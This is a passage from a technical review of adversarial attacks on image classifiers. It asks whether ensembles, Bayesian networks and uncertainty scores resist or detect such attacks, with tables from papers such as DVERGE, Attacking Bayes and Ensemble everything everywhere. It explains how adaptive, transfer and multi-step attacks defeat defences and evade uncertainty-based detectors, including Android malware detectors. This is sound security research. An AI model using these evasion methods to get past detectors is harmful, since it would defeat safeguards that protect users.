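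At (0.5, −0.5), two classifiers predict class A, two predict class B and one is undecided. If the logistic function turns their scores into probabilities, their mutual information is 0.13 nats. It is zero wherever y = 0, because all five scores are equal there, so a detector could use the increase to spot the attack. To avoid disagreement about the class, the attacker has to flip every member. Changing y moves the scores of the classifiers with t = 4 and t = −2 in opposite directions, so the shortest path runs straight along the line y = 0 to (0, 0) and has length 1.

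Even so, some single classifiers are at least as hard to fool as the ensemble. A classifier with t = 1 has exactly the same boundary as the average, and one with t = 0 has its boundary 1 away, farther than the ensemble's. In this example, a well-chosen single classifier can reproduce everything about the ensemble except the disagreement among its members.

The benefit also depends on the values of t cancelling, because averaging cannot remove a weakness that all the members share. Suppose the values are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation to 1.34, and a boundary with that slope is 0.60 away. With 100 members, the slope is typically 0.3 and the distance 0.96. But if the draws have a mean of 3, the averaged slope approaches 3 as members are added, and the distance approaches 0.32.

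Averaging also adds no protection against changes along the data. All five classifiers switch class at x = 0 when y is 0, so an attacker moving a point along the line has to move it a distance of 1 to change the output of any one classifier or of the ensemble.

### Unequal attacks on the digits

The MNIST results seem to support the claim at first, since the ensemble kept about twice DUQ's accuracy.

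| Model | Accuracy under transfer attack | Average L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| Bayesian neural network | 90.2% | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble of 30 networks | 85.9% | 10.9 |
| SNGP | 85.5% | 4.2 |
| DUQ | 43.5% | 8.7 |
| SWAG | 37.8% | 12.4 |

The changes differ in size by a factor of more than four. Penrod and colleagues adjusted each attack to fool the substitutes to a similar degree, leaving them with accuracies between 2% and 8%. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who can only check the substitute, but it means that differences in accuracy between the models may partly reflect the change sizes in the last column. The two most accurate models faced the smallest changes. SNGP matched the ensemble but faced changes less than half as large, so the table does not show which of the two is more robust.

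Some of these changes were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 10.9 on a 784-pixel digit is a root-mean-square change of 0.39 per pixel. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on digits needed an L2 change of only about 2.

The ensemble kept more accuracy than DUQ even against larger changes, so the mismatch in size does not explain its advantage. That advantage may still reflect how well each substitute imitated its target. One ordinary network could plausibly copy DUQ's boundary better than it could copy the average of 30 networks, and a poor copy gives a weak attack. Only an attack that uses the targets' own weights could rule this out.

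The number of boundaries does not explain the other rows. SNGP trains one network and did about as well as the ensemble, while SWAG averaged 30 sampled networks and did worse than DUQ. SWAG's members stay close to one solution, so they may share most of their off-manifold weaknesses, like classifiers with nearly the same t. But MC dropout also varies a single solution, and it had the highest accuracy, although the changes it faced were small.

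The shifts on the line dataset are also a weak test because they were random and equally likely to go up or down, whereas an attacker would choose the harmful direction. In the worked example, moving (1, 0) down by 1.1 gives an averaged score of −0.1, and moving it up by the same amount gives 2.1. Random shifts of that size would therefore fool the ensemble half the time, while an attacker would always succeed.

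### When averaging cancels the gradient

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves that the off-manifold slopes can cancel completely in infinitely wide Bayesian networks, as Carbone and co-workers had conjectured.

If a network has zero loss at every point of the data manifold, the loss is flat along the manifold, so any direction that increases it must lead off the manifold. The data do not determine the slope in those directions. Bortolussi and colleagues show that, for any slope v, an infinitely wide network can fit the manifold perfectly and have slope v at a given point, while another choice of weights fits equally well with slope −v. If the posterior gives both choices equal probability, their slopes cancel in the average.

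To prove that they do cancel, the paper uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of a Gaussian process at x is a weighted sum of kernel values between x and the training examples. Take a kernel that depends only on the inner product, g(x · x′), and let v be a direction at right angles to all the data. Moving x by a small amount s along v changes each kernel value at the rate

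$$\frac{d}{ds}\,g\big((x + s v)\cdot x'\big)\Big|_{s=0} = g'(x \cdot x')\,(v \cdot x') = 0$$

because v · x′ is zero for every training example x′. The average prediction therefore has no slope along v.

For the RBF kernel, one can go further and calculate the effect of a large step. If all the training data have y = 0, the kernel between (x, y) and a training point (x′, 0) is

$$e^{-(x-x')^2/2}\;e^{-y^2/2}$$

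The average score at (x, y) is then the score at (x, 0) multiplied by $e^{-y^2/2}$. Moving up from (x, 0) by 1 shrinks the score to 61% and moving up by 2 shrinks it to 14%, but no vertical move changes its sign. SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process with this kernel, so it could have the same protection without training many networks. However, the protection would apply to distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. The layers before the Gaussian process may turn a small off-manifold change in pixels into a harmful change in features.

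The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the network is infinitely wide, its weights have independent Gaussian priors, and the prediction averages over the true posterior. It also assumes that the data lie on a flat subspace, so that one direction can be perpendicular to all of the data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved manifold, because nearby training points usually dominate a prediction and the manifold is nearly flat around them.

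The average slope vanishes, but the individual slopes generally still vary, so each sampled network can still be easy to attack. The benefit also depends on what makes the networks differ. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that training members on random resamples of the data would not help, because resampling varies the predictions only along the manifold. Random starting weights should vary the off-manifold slopes, so deep ensembles may get part of the benefit, but the theorem does not cover them and the paper's experiments did not include them.

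In one experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues used data that lay on a line in a plane and measured the average slope at right angles to the line. With 16 hidden units, the slope was 0.056 for a Bayesian network sampled with HMC and 0.434 for an ordinary network. With 512 units, the slopes fell to 0.013 and 0.123. Greater width therefore reduced the slope even without Bayesian averaging.

They also attacked networks trained on digits and clothing, with limits of 0.1 and 0.05 on the change to each pixel. The table gives ordinary accuracy and the share of images on which PGD failed.

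| Training method | MNIST accuracy | PGD failed | FashionMNIST accuracy | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

Methods that averaged more faithfully were more robust, as the theory predicts, but they were also less accurate, and 91.4% accuracy is poor for MNIST. The PGD attack was fairly weak, with 15 steps from a single start. Against HMC, the one-step fast gradient sign method failed on 87.6% of the digits, and PGD hardly did better. That could mean that the averaged network is robust, or that its gradients are too small to guide an attack that would otherwise succeed.

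An attack that does not use the network's gradients could help tell these apart. Bortolussi and colleagues tried one, ZOO, and it also did much worse against the Bayesian networks. But ZOO estimates the gradient from many queries, so a nearly flat loss would hinder it too. Other researchers have since attacked Bayesian networks successfully.

### Plain ensembles under direct attack

The evidence on photographs is much less favourable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained ensembles of three, five and eight small residual networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. All were about 94% accurate on unaltered images. A white-box attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255, reduced accuracy to 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8% respectively. At 0.02, none of the ensembles classified any image correctly.

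Transfer attacks, which don't use the target's weights, were nearly as effective. Yang and colleagues tested them on separately trained ensembles, counting an image as correct only if the target classified all 30 altered versions correctly. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the three ensembles had accuracies of 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7%, so increasing the number of members from three to eight made almost no difference.

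Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found the same limit with ten larger networks. Averaging made them more robust than a single member at every attack strength, but the ensemble's accuracy at 8/255 was still about zero. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports a clearer benefit when the attacker has the harder task of finding one perturbation that changes the classification of many images, each to its own chosen class. Adding networks to the ensemble reduced the number of images that one perturbation could reclassify. This restriction does not apply to an attacker who can alter each image separately.

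Plain ensembles fail because their members share weaknesses. Yang and colleagues plotted the decision regions of three ordinarily trained networks around a test image and found that all three were vulnerable along the same direction. A measurement by Tramèr and colleagues, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites, helps to explain this. Along a given direction, the distance from an image to a model's boundary was on average larger than the gap between two models' boundaries. If one boundary is 1 unit from the image and another is 1.3 units away, an attacker who moves just over 0.3 units past the first also crosses the second.

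A common explanation for the shared weaknesses is that image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not notice and small changes to the image can alter. Training on the same data encourages every network to learn them. In the worked example, this would give t the same non-zero mean in all the members, which averaging cannot remove. It would also weaken the manifold argument, because the networks would be using a real regularity in the data rather than choosing arbitrarily where there are no data.

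Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* (2023), measured how similar the ensemble members' gradients are using the cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. For three independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, the three pairwise cosines added up to more than 0.376 on three quarters of the test images, an average of more than about 0.125 per pair.

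That sounds low, but it limits what averaging can achieve. If M gradients have equal length and an average pairwise cosine ρ, their average is shorter than each of them by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

With ρ = 0.125, the factor is 0.65 for three members and never falls below 0.35. If the scores were linear, the attacker would need a change only 2.8 times as large even against an unlimited number of members. Gradients at right angles would not help a small ensemble much more. For three members, the factor would be 0.58, so the change would have to be 1.7 times as large.

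Not every study finds that attacks transfer easily. *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports that adversarial examples made for one convolutional network mostly failed on networks with different hyperparameters. However, examples made for an ensemble transferred better, and transfer improved as the ensemble grew. An attacker could therefore train several substitute networks and make examples that target them all together.

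### Training the members to differ

One way to address shared weaknesses is to train the members together and reward them for being different. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, which leaves the probability of the correct class alone and spreads out the rest. Suppose two members both give a dog image a 90% probability of being a dog. ADP penalises them if both put the remaining 10% on "cat", and rewards them if one puts it on "cat" and the other on "truck".

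*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) instead uses a training penalty, GAL, to make the members' gradients less aligned, so that an attack step that harms one member should harm another less.

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, targets the weaknesses themselves. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take two training images, such as a cat and a truck, and change the truck slightly until one member's hidden features for it resemble those for the cat.
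2. Train all the other members to label the altered image "truck".
3. Do the same for each member in turn.

Each member thus learns to ignore the patterns that mislead the others, but it can keep non-robust features of its own. In an ensemble of three, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP and more than 80% between two of the three GAL members.

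The next table gives the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for ensembles of eight. The limits are again on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Training of the eight members | Unaltered images | Transfer attack, 0.01 | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 | White-box attack, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
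| GAL | 92.4% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE makes ensembles more robust to transfer attacks, and more so with more members. At a perturbation size of 0.03, accuracy rose from 51% with three members to 65% with eight. But those attackers used ordinary ensembles as substitute models. When they trained their substitutes with DVERGE too, the eight-member ensemble's accuracy fell to 32%.

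Against white-box attacks, DVERGE helps mainly when the changes to the input are very small, as the linear picture predicts. Each member can still be fooled, though in a different direction, so an attacker who combines all their gradients needs a larger change but not an enormous one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that no individual member was robust in three-member ensembles trained with ADP, DVERGE and a later method called TRS. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes that reducing transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust.

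Adversarial training was by far the best defence against the stronger white-box attack, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 percentage points. Adding more adversarially trained networks barely helped, as three kept 48.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 and eight kept 48.9%. Combining adversarial training with DVERGE recovered some of the lost accuracy on unaltered images but reduced robustness to large changes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that uses capacity for varied non-robust features has less left for robust ones.

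*TRS* (2021) provides a theory of when attacks transfer. Let S be the lowest cosine between two models' loss gradients at any input. For two accurate models and an effective attack on one of them, the probability that the attack also fools the other is at least roughly

$$C - k\,\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where C and k are positive constants that depend on the models and the attack. More similar gradients thus guarantee more transfer. But dissimilar gradients do not guarantee less, because two jagged boundaries can run close together while pointing in different directions almost everywhere. The models also need to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. TRS therefore penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness, and the paper reports that it clearly outperformed ADP, GAL and DVERGE against eight white-box attacks.

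Such reports need checking with stronger attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated three ensemble defences on CIFAR-10. ADP's accuracy fell from a reported 48% to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.01. At a limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from 57% to under 5% for an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, and to 1.5% for a defence that takes a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision.

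The error-correcting ensemble is a direct attempt to make an attacker cross many boundaries. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, each member predicts one digit of it, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest. If any two codewords differ in at least eight places, an attacker should have to change at least four members' answers. The low accuracy under attack suggests that one small change to the input could change that many at once. Philippon and Gagné (2023) later improved the architecture and diversity of such ensembles in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They found the improved ensembles more robust than regular ones, even under adaptive attacks, and adversarial training made them more robust still.

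### Many classifiers inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked for different decision boundaries inside a single network. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a 152-layer residual network and attacked the layers one at a time. An attack on one layer reduced that layer's accuracy to zero but had little effect on distant layers. The layers fell into roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and attacks on one group generally did not fool the others. For example, when an attack caused the final layer to classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still classified it as a dog.

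One defence combines the predictions of many layers and gives the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with added noise and small random shifts. A plain average would let one very confident layer override the rest. If three classifiers favour "dog" over "car" by 2, 2 and −7, the average favours "car" by 1, while the median favours "dog" by 2. The defence's combination rule, CrossMax, first rescales the scores so that no classifier or class can dominate, then takes the median or the third-highest score for each class.

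Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of their networks, without adversarial training, and reported accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about 5 percentage points above the best earlier one.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and tested it with stronger attacks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% under AutoAttack to 11% under the stronger attacks, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 48% to 14%. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, where the gradient does not point towards the nearest adversarial example even though one exists. As a check, they modified the model to guarantee that every input had an adversarial example nearby,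 and the attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of these examples.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracies near zero because of a mistake in the attack. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the changes to an image accumulated from round to round and could reach 160/255, well over the 8/255 limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that used all 54 layers available for prediction. Even the lower figures are better than the roughly zero accuracy of ten averaged networks at the same limit, but they are far below the original claim.

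Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked images and chose from a short list of classes. Most chose "road" for the altered house and "mountain" for the altered sea, as the model had. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, the usual test counts some reasonable answers as errors. Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked meaningful.

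## Do adversarial examples look uncertain when the attacker ignores the detector?

Adversarial examples sometimes look uncertain, but mainly when the attack is weak. A single gradient step tends to raise a network's uncertainty. An attack of many steps often leaves the network more certain than it is about ordinary images, even if the attacker is trying only to change the predicted class. Several early reports of successful detection used one-step attacks, and the best-known report depended on faulty code.

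### Why uncertainty could rise or fall

Under the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial attacks push images off the data manifold, where training hardly constrains the ensemble members. The members should therefore disagree on these images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) introduced an early detector based on this idea. It combined the disagreement between dropout passes with an estimate of how densely the training images lie around the input in the last hidden layer's feature space. DDU later measured a similar density.

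Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used the one-step fast gradient sign method to attack MC dropout and three other approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST digits. Accuracy fell quickly, and predictive entropy and mutual information both rose, as expected. Random noise had much the same effect, which fits the idea that the networks treat attacked digits as unfamiliar. It also means that harmless noise could trigger the detector.

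However, an attack can also reduce uncertainty, because it works by lowering the probability of the correct class or raising that of a wrong one. Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.8, 0.2), which have an entropy of 0.50 nats. As the attack proceeds, the prediction passes through (0.5, 0.5), where entropy peaks at 0.69, and may end at (0.01, 0.99), where it is 0.06. The prediction is therefore still uncertain just after the class changes, but becomes very confident if the attack continues. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it must eventually fall too.

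An image may lie well off the manifold and still get the same confident answer from every ensemble member, so a failure to detect attacks is not evidence that adversarial examples lie on the manifold.

### Ambiguous digits and off-manifold digits

Smith and Gal first tested whether mutual information can distinguish an off-manifold image from a merely ambiguous one. They turned one MNIST digit into another in two ways. First, they blended the pixels, which produces two faint digits on top of each other, unlike anything in the training set. Second, they blended the digits' codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Decoding a blended code gives a digit that still looks handwritten, such as something between a 1 and a 7.

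The dropout network's predictive entropy was high on both routes wherever the class was ambiguous. Its mutual information peaked in the middle of the pixel blend but stayed roughly level along the other route. The halfway images between 3,000 random pairs of digits showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that mutual information responds to something like distance from the manifold, if the autoencoder has learned the manifold reasonably well. But nobody pushed these images towards a confident prediction, so the experiment tests only one of the two opposing effects.

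Smith and Gal also explained why a cruder score often works about as well. Several detectors, including the one from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, use softmax variance: the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, averaged over the classes. Mutual information can be written as

$$MI = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)\log p_m(c) \;-\; \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c)\right]$$

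For p near 1, log p is approximately p − 1. Substituting this gives

$$MI \approx \sum_{c}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)^2 \;-\; \bar p(c)^2\right]$$

The terms linear in p cancel because the average of the $p_m(c)$ is $\bar p(c)$. The leading term of mutual information is therefore the variance summed over the classes, which is softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes.

The later terms can still matter. For two members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the summed variance and the mutual information are both 0.020. For (0.999, 0.001) and (0.95, 0.05), the variance is 0.0012 and the mutual information is 0.0155, about thirteen times as large, because log p is far from p − 1 when p is small. The two scores are therefore most likely to rank images differently when the averaged prediction is confident, as it is after a strong attack.

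### Cats and dogs

Results on MNIST often don't carry over to photographs, so Smith and Gal also tested dropout on pictures of cats and dogs. They took a 50-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. Dropout made only this last part of the network random, and they averaged 20 passes. The normal inputs were test photographs and copies of them with Gaussian noise.

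The experiment used three attacks. The fast gradient method takes one step, the basic iterative method takes many small ones, and the momentum iterative method also carries over part of each step into the next. Attack strength is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the AUROC of each score and the share of attacks on the dropout network that changed the predicted class.

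| Attack | Strength | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |

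An AUROC of 0.07 means that an adversarial image had higher entropy than a normal one in only 7% of random pairs. A detector that flagged the lowest entropy instead would have reached 0.93, well above mutual information's 0.73. But it would also flag clear, easy photographs and miss unfamiliar ones that got uncertain predictions, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack sooner.

Mutual information was the only score that stayed above 0.5, and Smith and Gal took this as support for using epistemic uncertainty. But among images whose class the fast gradient method had changed, mutual information did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 at strength 5 and 0.49 at strength 10. Smith and Gal suspected that this was related to the attack's low success rate but left the question open.

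### What was wrong with the experiment

This result has since been overturned. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the published code and found several errors:

- The batch-normalisation layers ran in training mode, and the code processed the clean, noisy and adversarial images separately. Each group's own averages therefore affected its uncertainty scores and could give the group away.
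- The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels were on a scale of 0 to 255. This erased most of the picture and made the noisy images nearly identical, so the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them.
- The attack software applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns (0.99, 0.01) into (0.73, 0.27), which weakens the attack.

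The clipping error alone could have raised the AUROC substantially, because the noisy images counted as normal. If they made up half of the normal inputs and all scored below the adversarial ones, a detector no better than chance on real photographs would have an AUROC of 0.75.

Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the attack with its intended ten steps. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest, which should rise if the rejected images are mostly adversarial. Accuracy stayed about level, as it would under random rejection, and with 40 steps it fell. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. The errors they describe affect only the cats-and-dogs experiment, not the digit interpolations or the variance derivation.

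They then ran their own tests on a set of images, half of them clean and half attacked. They scored each image by predictive entropy and averaged the accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector gets 87.5%, random rejection gets 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first gets 12.5%. The attacker in the table below knew the weights but tried only to change the predicted class.

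| Dataset | Method | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% |

Two variational methods behaved much like MC dropout. The good result against the one-step attack is partly due to attacks that failed, since the CIFAR-10 network still classified 26% of those images correctly. But failed attacks can't fully explain such a large difference between the columns. Rawat and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for the attack they used but not for stronger ones.

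The exception is HMC on MNIST, which stayed above chance against 40 attack steps. HMC also approximates the posterior most faithfully, so better inference may help somewhat. But that network had only about 100,000 weights, and HMC did slightly worse than chance on images of clothing. None of these tests included a deep ensemble.

Other work also finds that the result depends on the attack. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a network designed to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar inputs. It rejected digits altered by a strong enough one-step attack, but the multi-step PGD attack fooled it as reliably as it fooled an ordinary network. *SDE-Net* (2020) tested its own uncertainty method and several others against PGD on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Its AUROC was still above 0.8 after 100 steps, while the others had dropped to around 0.7 after 60.

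*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a small study of landmine images, found by contrast that uncertainty rose under both kinds of attack, and more under PGD than under the one-step method. It shows this on only a few example images, which are weak evidence of how a detector would perform.

### Confident gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal also looked for inputs on which the dropout network is certain but shouldn't be. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit to two numbers, so every point on a plane decodes to an image. Colouring each point by the dropout network's mutual information for its image gives a map of the network's uncertainty.

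Mutual information was low around the training digits and mostly higher farther away. But in some regions far from any digit, the decoded images were nonsense and the network was still confident. The network classified one shapeless blot as a 2 with high confidence. An attacker who only follows the gradient towards a wrong class could end up in such a region without looking for it.

Smith and Gal attribute the holes, where the network is falsely confident, to dropout, which tends to describe one mode of the posterior and miss the rest. If so, networks trained from different random starts should have holes in different places. Smith and Gal trained a small ensemble of dropout networks, pooled all their passes, and found that some of the holes disappeared. This observation still seems fair and is consistent with later measurements of how much independently trained networks disagree. But they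 judged the improvement from the map and did not test whether the ensemble detected more attacks. They also note that the pooled passes approximate the posterior well only if its modes are about equally likely and training reaches each of them about equally often.

### Attacks made on another network

An attack might be easier to detect when the attacker lacks the target's weights, because the attack is not tuned to the target. *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Wang, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MNIST with MC dropout and SGLD, a low-compute sampler that adds noise to training. The attacker knew the architecture and the weights of one sampled network. The defender sampled 1,000 networks and used the variance of their predictions as the detection score. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 units.

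| Network attacked | Attack | AUROC, MC dropout | AUROC, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropout sample | One step | 0.895 | 0.940 |
| A dropout sample | PGD | 0.884 | 0.940 |
| An SGLD sample | One step | 0.550 | 0.838 |
| An SGLD sample | PGD | 0.569 | 0.850 |

MC dropout detected attacks on its own samples but did little better than chance on attacks made for SGLD, while SGLD detected both. Wang and colleagues concluded that sampling methods like SGLD could outperform MC dropout on tasks that depend on uncertainty estimates. Part of the gap may come from how the test counts failed attacks. If an altered digit does not fool the dropout network, its uncertainty may be as low as an ordinary digit's, and the AUROC counts that as a miss.

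No one seems to have re-tested the SGLD figures directly, but later results for HMC make them hard to generalise. HMC samples the posterior more faithfully than SGLD, yet its detection of adversarial clothing images still fell below chance when the attacker used the averaged prediction. An attack on one posterior sample is weaker than an attack on the averaged prediction. Wang and colleagues called for tests on CIFAR-10 and for attacks that take the detector into account.

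A transferred attack can also defeat a deep ensemble completely. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) altered 1,100 malicious Android apps to fool a substitute network, then gave them to four kinds of malware detector. They built each kind in several versions, including an ordinary network, MC dropout and a deep ensemble.

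| Malware detector | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MultimodalNN | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | 85.5% | 93.6% | 90.6% |
| Droidetec | 66.0% | 67.3% | 80.9% |

The figures are the share of altered apps that the detector still classified as malicious. In the first two rows the expected calibration error was 1.000, so every version misclassified every app with complete confidence, and no uncertainty threshold could have helped. Averaging helped Droidetec, but the larger difference is between rows. The substitute imitated DeepDrebin, whereas DeepDroid uses the sequence of program instructions, which the attacker had not targeted. Networks that use different features of an app may therefore protect better than several networks that use the same ones.

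Malware is only a loose analogue of photographs, because an attacker can add a great deal to an app as long as it still works, while an image attack can usually change each pixel by only a few intensity levels.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

If ordinary members agree too readily off the manifold, one could train them not to. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, added random noise to each training image and penalised the members for agreeing on the noisy copy:

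$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde x)^\top p_m(\tilde x)$$

Here x is the clean image, y its label, $\tilde x$ the noisy copy and N the number of ensemble members. If two members both predict (0.9, 0.1) for the noisy copy, the dot product of their predictions is 0.82. If one instead predicts (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.18. The penalty applies even when both members are right, so training pushes the members to disagree when an image is slightly disturbed.

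At test time, each of the five members ranks the classes, giving 0 to its top-ranked class, 1 to the second and so on. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each class and flags the image if the lowest total is above a threshold. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy on the images that the detector accepted.

| Input | Flagged | Accepted with the wrong class |
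|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 4.6% | 15% |
| Harmless random noise | 39.2% | 10% |
| One-step attack, weights known | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative attack, weights known | 48.8% | 50% |
| DeepFool, weights known | 42.6% | 35% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, weights known | 68.1% | 30% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, defence unknown | 6.4% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that the detector caught 68.1% of adversarial images when the attacker used the ensemble's weights but ignored its disagreement. When the attacker knew nothing about the defence, the detector caught only 6.4%. About half of the uninformed attacker's images failed to fool the classifier, which makes the low rate less alarming, but 47% were misclassified and went undetected, a higher share than the better-informed attacker achieved.

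The detector also flagged 39.2% of images with harmless noise, which is another reason for caution because it suggests the detector is partly responding to disturbance of any kind. No one seems to have independently re-evaluated this ensemble. The 68.1% is a valid measurement, but the paper's own results already show that it is not a typical detection rate.

### DUQ, SNGP, DDU and SWAG

There appear to be no published AUROC figures for DUQ, SNGP, DDU or SWAG at detecting adversarial photographs. Penrod and colleagues measured how several of these methods' uncertainty changed on attacked digits, but not how well that uncertainty separated attacked digits from normal ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) compared SNGP with MC dropout on medical images, but its abnormal inputs were natural images from other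 datasets. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested six existing detectors against attacks on CIFAR-10, none of them a deep ensemble or a single-network method compared here. Research on uncertainty and research on adversarial detection seem to use largely separate baselines.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that DUQ's predicted class and its certainty both come from the distance to the nearest centroid, so an attack that moves the features towards a wrong centroid also lowers the uncertainty without having to target it. An attack that stopped about halfway between two centroids would be easy to flag, but one that continued until it was close to the wrong centroid would look as certain as an ordinary image. The uncertainty would rise and then fall, as entropy does. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish how often an attack within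 8/255 can get that close.

*UNBUS* (2022) used SWAG and deep ensembles to estimate the uncertainty of a botnet detector (botnets are networks of hijacked computers) on perturbed samples. Attacks on such data face different limits from attacks on pixels, so the results are weak evidence about photographs.

The closest evidence for DDU comes from detectors that also use hidden features. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) used PGD to make CIFAR-10 images be misclassified as automobiles, then compared their hidden activations with those of real automobiles. The two differed clearly in several layers of a Bayesian network, but the difference was much less visible in an ordinary network. Hidden activations can therefore still differ when the output is confident. But the most useful layers were deep ones for PGD and earlier ones for Carlini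 and Wagner's attack, and the detector had to be trained on examples of attacks. DDU uses only the final features and is trained only on ordinary images, so it might miss what this detector finds.

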